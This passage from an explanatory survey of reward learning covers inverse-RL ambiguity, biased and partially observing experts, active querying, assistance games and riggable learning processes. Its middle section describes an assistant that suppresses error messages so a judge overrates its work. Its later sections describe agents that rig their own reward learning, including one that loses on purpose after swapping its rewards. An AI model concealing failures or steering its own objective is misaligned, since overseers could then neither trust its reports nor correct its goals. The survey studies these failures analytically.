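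Potential shaping explains the result for the discount. Suppose the learner assumes a discount of 0.9 but the expert's is 0.89. At 0.9, a potential of 1,000 on B has no effect on behaviour, so the learner may pick a reward that includes it. At 0.89, entering B adds 900 and leaving one step later subtracts only 890, so the learned reward makes every step in B worth an extra 10, far more than A is worth.

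This can't happen if the learner knows that the reward depends only on the room. With a Boltzmann-rational expert, it would then estimate that A is worth 0.593 more than B, while the true difference is 0.6. The theorem covers all possible rewards, including very strange ones, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results.

They also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to nearly opposite rewards under either of the noisy models. An expert with $\beta = 5$ and rewards (0.001, 0, 0) goes to A about 33.4% of the time, and one with rewards (0, 0, 0.001) does so about 33.3% of the time. A learner that is off by a fraction of a percentage point could confuse them. These experts barely care where they are. But a rule against small numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because shaping can make the numbers in such rewards arbitrarily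 large.

The results show that no general guarantee is available, but they leave open how large the errors usually are, because that depends on how real experts depart from the model.

### Biases can help a learner that knows about them

Suppose someone locks the door between A and B while the expert is in B. A far-sighted expert goes through C to reach A. A short-sighted expert, who considers only the reward in the next room, stays in B because the reward is 0.4 there and 0 in C.

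A learner that assumes this expert is optimal will conclude that staying in B forever is at least as good as going round. With C worth nothing, this would make B worth at least 90% as much as A, when it is really worth 40% as much. But a learner that knows the expert is short-sighted will correctly conclude that B is at least as good as C, which the far-sighted expert's behaviour in this house wouldn't have shown.

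In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found both effects in simulations. They built eight kinds of irrational expert, each by changing one part of the calculation an optimal expert would make. Some were short-sighted, some were too optimistic, and some overestimated their control over chance events. In random environments with ten states and 64 possible rewards, seven of the eight kinds could be more informative than a rational expert if the bias had the right strength and the learner modelled it correctly, and optimism helped most.

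A learner can sometimes infer more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour, because the irrational behaviour varies more with the reward. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, so the learner found out almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and watching this driver removed about half of the learner's uncertainty.

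When the learner instead treated every bias as Boltzmann noise, it could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the evidence and kept its initial ones. Such a learner expects the expert to rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, so when the expert repeats one, the learner takes this as strong evidence that it wasn't a mistake.

The learner often didn't need an exact model, though. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise, and so did a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. Each simulated expert had a single bias, while real people have many at once, including some nobody has described yet. Learning the biases from data is also difficult. Chan and colleagues note that an earlier attempt gained very little over the Boltzmann model.

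### Experts who see only part of what happened

An expert can reason perfectly well and still give misleading answers because they didn't see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this for comparisons of the kind developers use to train language models. The judge sees some observations $o$ of a path $\xi$ and forms a belief $B(\xi' \mid o)$ about which path really occurred. They then rate what they saw by its expected return:

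$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid o(\xi))\, G(\xi')$$

A learner that assumes the judge saw everything will learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the true return $G$.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The judge sees only the log, where a failed installation leaves an error message unless the assistant suppresses it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have hidden a failure or may never have tried.

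Suppose, for illustration, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6, and not trying 0. If the error message is missing and the judge thinks a hidden failure and not trying are equally likely, the judge rates the log at −3. The hidden failure therefore gets a better rating than the visible one, even though it is worse. The assistant learns to suppress errors unless the judge thinks there is at least a five in six chance that a missing message is due to a hidden failure.

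Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant looks better by making the judge overestimate it more. In another failure, which they call overjustification, the assistant gives up real value so that the judge won't underestimate it. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, so a sceptical judge may think the assistant didn't try. The assistant learns to fill the log with details that the user would rather not see. If the observations are deterministic and the policies that look best are not the best ones, the learned policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the best policy.

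Could the learner avoid this by modelling what the judge sees? Lang and colleagues give an exact answer for a learner that knows the judge's beliefs and has unlimited comparisons. Apart from a constant, the answers determine the return up to any change $G'$ that comes from some reward function and satisfies

$$\sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid o)\, G'(\xi') = 0 \quad \text{for every possible } o$$

In other words, the learner can't detect a change that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge sees.

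Suppose a camera in the three-room house covers only A, and a judge who sees nobody there thinks B and C are equally likely. The judge's comparisons can show that a step outside A is worth 0.2 on average. But rewards of (1, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0, 0.4) for A, B and C both fit those comparisons, and no recordings from this camera can distinguish them. Unlike potential shaping, which is usually harmless to a learner that stays in the same environment, this ambiguity can change which policy is best there.

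The ambiguity also remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the comparisons fix only the average value of the two cases. A reward that assigns enormous value to success with suppressed messages can therefore fit the comparisons, as long as it assigns correspondingly less to ordinary success. An assistant trained on that reward would suppress messages even though its model of the judge was correct. The example with the overfull log does not have this ambiguity.

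Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which the usual method learned the wrong policy. Modelling the judge's limited view led to the right policy in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned return. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results but compatible with them, because Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend on freedom that the evidence leaves in the reward. Lang and colleagues assume that the comparisons have already removed any such freedom from the return. Their learner still needs a roughly correct model of what the judge believes after each observation. People don't have beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling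 only the features that matter to the judge, or letting the judge ask the AI what happened.

### Why a wrong model can hurt an active learner more

A passive learner uses its model of the expert to interpret evidence, and an active learner also uses it to choose queries. A mistake in the model can therefore lead an active learner both to choose worse queries and to misinterpret the answers.

Suppose an expert rates rooms by size, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true rating is the square of the size. The learner wrongly assumes that rating is a straight-line function of size. The best way to estimate a straight line is to ask about its two ends, so the learner asks about the smallest and largest rooms. The expert rates them 0 and 1, and the learner concludes that the rating equals the size, which is too high for every room in between.

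A learner that asks about rooms at random will also fit a straight line, but with enough answers its mean squared error falls to 1/180, compared with 1/30 for the active learner. If both had assumed a curve of the right form, choosing its questions would not have made the active learner less accurate in the long run.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested what happens when a learner chooses questions by information gain but its model is wrong. In one simulation, which is close to reward learning, the learner had 200 gambles it could ask about, each with a possible win and a possible loss, and the simulated person accepted or declined each gamble offered. The learner assumed that people maximise expected utility. When this was true, adaptive questions led to accurate predictions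 faster than random ones. When the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, a model from psychology that usually describes such choices better, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones.

A learner with a wrong model can ask harmful questions without seeking out the cases where the model is most misleading. Sloman and colleagues expected a wrong model to steer the learner toward cases like these, but in their experiments with straight lines and curves, the choice of questions didn't depend on the answers or on how wrong the model was. The learner asked the same unrepresentative questions every time, and they did more harm when the model was further from the truth. In the gambling simulation, earlier answers did influence later questions, so unrepresentative questions and a pull toward misleading cases may both have played a part.

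The problem shrank in both kinds of experiment when the learner assumed that the answers were noisier than they really were. In the experiment with lines and curves, nearly all of the benefit came from how the learner interpreted the answers rather than from a change in the questions. However, this assumption also makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from each answer. Sloman and colleagues also suggest mixing in some exploratory questions.

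Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error into parts. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best approximation the model allows, and $\hat f$ what the learner ends up with. The mean squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

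The first term comes from the model, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second comes from learning the wrong version of the model. The third is positive if the two errors tend to point the same way and negative if they tend to cancel. In the room-size example, the three terms for the active learner are 1/180, 1/36 and 0, so most of its error comes from its choice of questions.

Tang and colleagues propose a rule that favours questions that are informative, resemble the cases the learner will face later, and are likely to make the errors cancel. With a wrong model, this rule gave better predictions than information gain or random choice in three simulated tasks, which were fitting a curve, locating the source of a sound, and measuring how a drug moves through the body. In the last two, its questions were less representative than those of any other method compared, so asking representative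 questions isn't the only way to limit the errors a wrong model causes. None of the tasks involved human preferences.

### Questions outside the expert's experience

The most informative questions about an expert's reward are often the strangest. Examples include a gamble whose outcome lasts forever, a reliable door that leads to the wrong room, and a recording in which nothing happens. The learner's model may predict the expert's behavior well in a familiar house but poorly on these questions.

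Even locking A can mislead the learner if the expert doesn't know about the lock. The lock is informative because the expert has to do something new, but an expert in C who keeps trying the door to A stays in C. The learner then concludes that C is at least as good as B, when the expert prefers B.

A learner can be wrong about which options the expert had in mind, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic for reward learning. Even a small misunderstanding by the expert about chance events could matter, because Skalse and Abate's theorem on dynamics applies equally when the learner is right about the environment and the expert is wrong.

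Giving the expert time to explore the locked house would solve this particular problem, but each query would take longer. The learner could also ask the expert to compare a step in B with a step in C. If the expert picks B, that conflicts with their behaviour in the locked house, so the learner knows that something in its model is wrong. This check can reveal that the expert has a false belief about a door, but not that the expert is minimising (0, 0.6, 1), because the contrary expert's answer would agree with their behaviour.

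## Experts who teach and assistants that decide when to ask

An expert who knows that a learner is watching may act differently from one who thinks they are alone. Suppose the expert in the three-room house starts in C and knows that the learner will soon have to live there with A locked. If the expert goes straight to A, the learner finds out nothing about how B compares with C. If the expert spends one step in B on the way, their return falls from 9 to 8.46, but the learner gets a hint that B is better than C. A learner who takes the hint will choose B, which is worth 4, instead of choosing between B and C at random, which is worth 2 on average. An expert who cares about the learner's results as much as their own would therefore go through B.

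### A game with one hidden reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this situation as a game between a human and a robot, who correspond to our expert and learner. At the start, chance draws a reward parameter $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the expert sees the result. At every step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same payment:

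$$R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$$

The game gives no separate reward for teaching or learning. The expert still has a reason to teach, and the learner to learn, because a learner that knows more about $\theta$ can get more reward for both of them. The learner's goal is always to increase the expert's reward, not to adopt the expert's preferences as its own. For example, a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should make them coffee, not try to get coffee for itself.

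Finding the best pair of policies for two players with private information is usually extremely hard. Here the only private information is $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the problem to planning for a single decision maker who can't see $\theta$. The learner doesn't need to remember the whole history, because its current beliefs about $\theta$ contain everything relevant. But using the best pair requires the players to agree on their strategies beforehand, and nobody can program the human to follow a chosen strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how two independent players would arrive at such a pair.

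### Why a good performance can be a poor lesson

Ordinary IRL assumes that the expert acts as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with a small example that acting this way can be worse than teaching, even when the learner expects the expert not to teach.

The expert makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the learner then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. An expert who ignores the learner makes two of whichever item is worth more, and would make one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. A learner that expects this makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, and 50 of each after seeing one of each.

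Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the expert very slightly prefers staples:

| Expert makes | Worth | Learner makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The expert gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the learner's. The same reasoning applies for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), because $92(1-\theta)$ and $92\theta$ are then both below 51. If the learner knows that the expert reasons this way, its best responses stay the same, so neither player has a reason to change.

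Teaching raises the total, averaged over all values of $\theta$, only from 69 to 69.27, because most experts have a clear preference and their ordinary behaviour already shows it. Telling the learner the exact value of $\theta$ would raise the total to 69.28, so the expert's three possible actions convey almost everything the learner needs to choose among its three responses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in simulated grids. The expert steered for the first half of the game, and the learner started the second half from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known place. The learner assumed a maximum-entropy expert. One simulated expert simply maximised reward, and the other chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

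$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the features along the path, $\phi_\theta$ is the total the learner would expect from an expert with weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much the expert cares about teaching. The second term favours paths that lead the learner to infer roughly the right weights.

In a grid with two good areas, the ordinary expert went to the better one and stayed there, so the learner found the highest reward but learned little about the other rewards, while the teaching expert visited both areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, the teaching expert's learner had significantly lower regret, less error in its weights, and a closer match between the behaviour those weights implied and the true behaviour ($F > 962$ and $p < 0.0001$ for each). On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3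 features than with 10, which suggests that fewer weights are easier to teach.

Teaching worked best when the learner expected a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. A learner that expects random behaviour can't learn from any path, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish rewards with the same best path. The simulated teacher also knew which algorithm the learner was using, which a human teacher may not.

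### Mistaking a lesson for ordinary behaviour

A learner can mistake an expert's lesson for ordinary behaviour, or read a lesson into ordinary behaviour. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistake is worse.

In one of their examples, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and wants to find out whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, an ordinary expert walks on it half the time, while a teaching expert always does, to show the robot that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the expert stay on the pavement. If it assumes the expert is ordinary, it will put the chance that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes the expert is teaching, it will rule grass out completely. Ruling grass out is far too confident if the expert is actually ordinary, because an ordinary expert stays on the pavement half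 the time even when grass is allowed. If the expert is actually teaching, a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour will be too cautious, but its belief will still move in the right direction.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in every game where both players share the payoff. Let $H_0$ be the ordinary expert and $R_0$ the learner that responds best to them. Let $H_1$ be an expert who teaches $R_0$, and $R_1$ the learner that responds best to $H_1$. If $U_{ij}$ is the payoff when expert $H_i$ is paired with learner $R_j$, then

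$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}$$

The outer inequalities hold because each learner is the best response to its own kind of expert. The middle one holds because an expert who teaches $R_0$ does at least as well as one who ignores it. So a learner that takes a teaching expert's demonstrations literally never does worse than a learner that looks for a lesson in the behaviour of an expert who isn't teaching.

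The proof depends on the teacher helping a learner that takes everything literally, but the detour through B might not help such a learner. If the learner assumes the expert is optimal, it can explain a visit to B followed by a move to A only if the two rooms are worth the same. It might then settle in B while A is open and earn 4 instead of 10, so a teacher can do harm by planning for a more sophisticated learner than the one watching.

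Milli and Dragan studied how people behave using data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants. Each participant crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points scored by a second person who would learn from their demonstration, and this group was more likely to visit several safe colours or loop over safe tiles.

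As the theorem predicts, treating ordinary behaviour as teaching was a worse mistake than taking teaching literally. The literal learner even did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant. This was partly because only 70% of these people fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The mixture doesn't explain the whole result, so people must also differ from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify. Giving the learner a model that predicted the demonstrations better didn't help, and Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictor of behaviour can be worse at inferring the reward behind it.

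### Does the game need to identify the reward?

Amin and colleagues object that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only a single environment, so the usual ambiguity about the reward remains. An expert who wants to teach can show what they want in more ways, but only through actions the environment allows.

However, the game's purpose is good joint action, which may not require knowing the exact reward. In the office-supplies game, experts with $\theta = 0.6$ and $\theta = 0.9$ both make two paperclips. The learner can't tell these experts apart, but it doesn't need to, because it makes 90 more paperclips either way. Amin and colleagues accept a similar point in their setting, where a learner that faces the same task every day can copy the first demonstration.

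The reply works only if the game covers everything the learner will later have to do. If someone might lock A, the game's description of the house should include whether the door is locked. Knowing how B compares with C would then affect the payoff, and both players would have a reason to make sure the learner knows it. If the designer never thought of the lock, the objection still holds.

### What a question is worth

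A learner that can ask the expert directly has to decide whether the answer is worth the trouble. Let $U(a)$ be the return from a later plan $a$, and $q$ the expert's answer. The net value of a question is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid q]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] - c_{\text{time}} - c_{\text{delay}}$$

The first two terms measure how much the learner expects the answer to improve its plan. The others are penalties for using the expert's time and for the delay. If both penalties are zero, the value of asking can't be negative, because the learner could always ignore the answer. A learner that maximises the expert's true reward therefore has no reason to avoid such a question, though other learners may.

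Suppose the learner considers (1, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) equally likely and has to live in the house with A locked. Without asking, its best choice is C, which yields 4.5 on average. A reliable answer to "B or C?" lets it get 4 in the first case and 9 in the second, an average of 6.5, so the answer is worth 2. If we subtract 0.5 for the expert's time, an immediate answer has a net value of 1.5. The table shows what happens if the answer takes longer.

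| Steps until the answer | Net value if the learner earns nothing meanwhile | Net value if it waits in C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| 3 | −0.26 | 0.96 |
| 10 | −2.73 | 0.20 |

A learner that does useful work while it waits can still gain from an answer that takes ten steps to arrive, but one that stops work until it hears back shouldn't ask if the answer takes three.

With A open, the same question is worthless because the learner goes to A whatever the expert says. Its information gain is still one bit, the same as with A locked, so a learner can't use information gain alone to decide when to stop asking. If there is a 20% chance that someone will later lock A, asking now is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 assigned to the expert's time. If the expert will still be available then, the learner should wait and ask only if A is locked. Ignoring delays, waiting is worth 0.2 ×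 (2 − 0.5) = 0.3 after accounting for the expert's time.

Two papers from 2025 study versions of this decision. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), a language-model agent has a fixed budget for help, such as a stronger model or extra computation, and a separate "helper" policy learns when to use it. The help is with doing the task rather than learning what someone wants, but the trade-off is similar, since asking too often wastes resources and asking too rarely lets an overconfident agent fail.

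*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) considers an agent that can ask a mentor for help at any step and may be unable to undo a mistake. It proves that any algorithm with a certain guarantee of avoiding catastrophe in this setting also earns a high reward, so an agent with a mentor doesn't have to give up effectiveness to be safe.

### Learning first or learning along the way

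In many designs, one part of the system learns the expert's reward and another acts on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues compared this with an assistant that does both at once.

On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah described a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies have the same crust. An assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A two-stage system can't form this plan, because it has to finish asking before it starts to bake. Making the crust is like waiting in C while the expert's answer is on its way, except that the crust is useful whatever Alice says.

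The second advantage Shah describes is that an assistant can ask only the questions that affect its later plans. A two-stage system can also choose informative questions, but the part that asks them has no information about which differences will affect the other part's actions. The two approaches are equivalent if all communication must come before any action.

Shah's distinction is about what the finished system does, not how developers train it. They could use human feedback to train either kind, so training on comparisons doesn't by itself determine whether a model will ask good questions later.

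*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies the same idea to an assistant that gives advice and leaves the decisions to the person. The assistant is uncertain about the person's reward and biases, and reduces that uncertainty only where it affects its own decisions.

An assistant can ask people what they prefer before they know. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning which options they like. In its simulations, assistants that correctly modelled this learning helped all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. An assistant that assumed the person already knew what they liked, and that their only errors were random, could be worse than no assistant.

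### Assistants that infer instead of asking

Until recently, researchers had solved such games, now usually called assistance games, only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant can move, place or break blocks, or do nothing. Each correct change earns both of them a point, and each wrong one loses them both a point.

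A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, mostly learned to leave the blocks alone, because its guesses early in training were usually wrong. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, and a separate search procedure that uses these predictions to compare the assistant's possible actions.

The assistant also needs a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes and compared several models. One that approximated a Boltzmann-rational builder predicted people's actions much worse than one that imitated the recordings, with a loss of 12.2 compared with 1.9. They chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which had a loss of 2.0 and built about as fast as people. The table shows how three assistants did with this simulated builder.

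| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

It also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

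This assistant can't ask questions because the game has no action for asking them. It infers what it can and holds back when it is unsure. Once the person has outlined the foundation, it digs out the rest, which takes little knowledge of the plan. If it builds a wall too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it removes the others. The correction gives the assistant information it couldn't ask for, but only after it has made the mistake.

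Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, training chat assistants in a similar game, where messages are the actions and the user's task is hidden. They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions because it would earn its reward at the end of the conversation rather than for each response.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied an assistance game that repeats many times. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and learns the reward they both received. They proved that, over many rounds, an efficient assistant can guarantee the pair at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a loss per round that shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless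 RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

This assistant doesn't ask either. It learns a convention, meaning which response each of the person's actions calls for, rather than a reward function. The person's preference may change every round, as long as earlier rounds don't influence it, so there may be no fixed preference to find.

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tries to increase a person's empowerment, roughly how much their actions can influence what happens next, instead of inferring their reward. In the three-room house, it might unlock a door without knowing which room the expert prefers. This works if the expert chooses the room, but not if the assistant has to choose for them.

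A well-designed learner may therefore deliberately leave much of the reward unidentified. In the open house, it has no reason to find out whether the expert prefers B to C. But this decision is only as good as the learner's forecast of what it will have to do. If it doesn't consider that A might be locked, and someone locks A while the expert is away, it gets only 4.5 on average. Asking a question earlier, at a penalty of 0.5, would have raised that to 6.5.

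## When the learner can steer what it learns

Suppose again that A is locked and the learner considers (1, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) equally likely. Asking "B or C?" raises its expected return from 4.5 to 6.5. Now suppose it could instead ask a leading question, to which the expert always answers "C". A learner that takes every answer as final will prefer the leading question, because after hearing "C" it would stay at C and expect 0.9 per step, or 9 in total. Under the expert's true reward, it earns 4.5 on average, the same as if it had never asked.

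A learner that treats answers as evidence about a fixed reward would ask the plain question. It knows the expert would answer "C" to the leading question under either reward, so it would learn nothing from asking it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while they act and are scored by the one they have learned by the end. Such an agent may score higher if it hears one answer rather than another.

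### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $R(h)$ be the total reward that a reward function $R$ gives to that history. A learning process $\rho$ turns each history into probabilities $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ for the possible reward functions. If $\xi$ stands for the agent's initial beliefs about the world, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

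$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

The history appears in both factors of the inner sum. The agent can therefore raise its score either by earning more under a given reward function or by acting so that the process settles on one that is easier to satisfy.

To define rigging, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions that a history leaves possible:

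$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

A process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the expected result

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push the result in a direction it prefers.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. Let $\mu$ be a possible world, meaning a full account of how everything, including the expert, would respond to the agent. A process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule $\eta$, linking worlds to reward functions, for which

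$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

If a learning process is uninfluenceable, the right reward is a fact about the world, and the history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

### Banker or doctor?

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer settles the question permanently. The child will earn 10 if it learns the banker reward and 1 if it learns the doctor reward. The rule "believe the parent you ask" can have any of the three properties, depending on what the child expects the parents to say.

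| The child's initial beliefs | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, at even odds | The same answer the mother would give | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, at even odds | Banker or doctor, at even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
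| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is a fact that either can reveal. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, it learns nothing by asking. It chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, and it will ask the mother because her answer leads to a reward of 10 rather than 1.

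With all four combinations equally likely, neither parent is more likely than the other to say banker, so the child can't make either career more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But the world doesn't determine which career is right. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If the mother says banker, the child becomes certain that banking is right while this world is still possible, so banking must be right in it. If the father says doctor, the same argument makes medicine right in it. Both can't be true, so no rule $\eta$ exists.

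A small change in what an agent can do may make a learning process riggable. The post *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns rewards for admitting forum users who know a password. If the bot can only ask for the password, it learns whether each user knows it, but if it can send any message, it can tell everyone the password and then admit them all.

### Reversing a lesson without rigging it

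An agent can manipulate an unriggable process too. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent may take an action that swaps the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Whether or not it does this, its goal is equally likely to be a white win or a white loss, so the process is unriggable. But against an equally strong opponent who is trying to win, the agent could earn the reward about half the time without the swap and almost always with it, by losing on purpose, so it makes the swap.

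Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward after every history, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The two processes also have the same optimal policies. For the parents who may disagree, the counterpart makes the reward a fixed fact about each world, though an odd one:

| What the parents would say | Reward in the uninfluenceable counterpart |
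|---|---|
| Both banker | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| One banker, one doctor | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| Both doctor | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ |

When the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to be someone who would say banker or someone who would say doctor. The rewards in these two cases average to $R_B$, as in the original process.

This equivalence does not help with the chess player. It means that swapping the rewards is the best policy for some fixed reward, but that reward may not be one anyone intended.

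### Giving up reward with certainty

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose a policy that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother now has a penalty of 1 under both rewards. The child gets 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker reward if it asks the mother, and 1 under the doctor reward if it asks the father. It still asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1.

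But asking the father is better by 1 under both the banker reward (10 against 9) and the doctor reward (1 against 0). The child never makes either comparison, because its choice of parent also changes the reward it uses to judge the result. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if every possible outcome of some alternative policy is better than every possible outcome of its own, under every reward function the learning process could produce.

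They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does make one. Relabelling replaces the reward functions with others, preserving weighted averages and leaving the rest of the process unchanged. A riggable process therefore doesn't always waste reward, because that depends on which rewards the agent is learning about. Without the charge, for example, the child loses no reward by asking the mother, whichever reward function is correct.

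### The two parents in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues put this example in a 4-by-3 grid. The agent starts next to the father, a pile of money and a stethoscope, and two squares away from the mother. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each move costs 0.1 under both. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. An agent that hasn't asked gives each reward a probability of one half.

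They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, which pursues the reward it would have learned if it had walked straight to the mother. They calculated true returns by treating the mother's answer as correct. Both agents learned their policies by trial and error, with 1,000 runs for each setup.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true return | Counterfactual agent's return |
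|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either one equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks the mother a question whose answer it can already predict, because under this process it gets credit only for an answer it has heard. Going straight to the money would be better by 0.4 under either reward, so asking is a sacrifice with certainty.

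When both parents would say doctor, the agent does not ask. Until someone answers, half its score comes from the banker reward, so taking the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope is worth 0.7. Under the doctor reward, which the agent could have predicted, the money adds nothing and the move subtracts 0.1 from the score.

With all four combinations equally likely, the agent can't make either answer more probable, so it saves two moves by asking the father, who is nearer. In the half of cases where the parents disagree, it fetches the wrong item and gets −0.3. This loss depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer were correct, asking him would be the right policy, and the counterfactual agent would be following the wrong parent.

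Armstrong and colleagues used a tiny grid and built the flawed learning rule into the agent on purpose. Their results illustrate what such a rule rewards, but they can't show how often larger systems contain one.

### Asking to know, or asking for an answer
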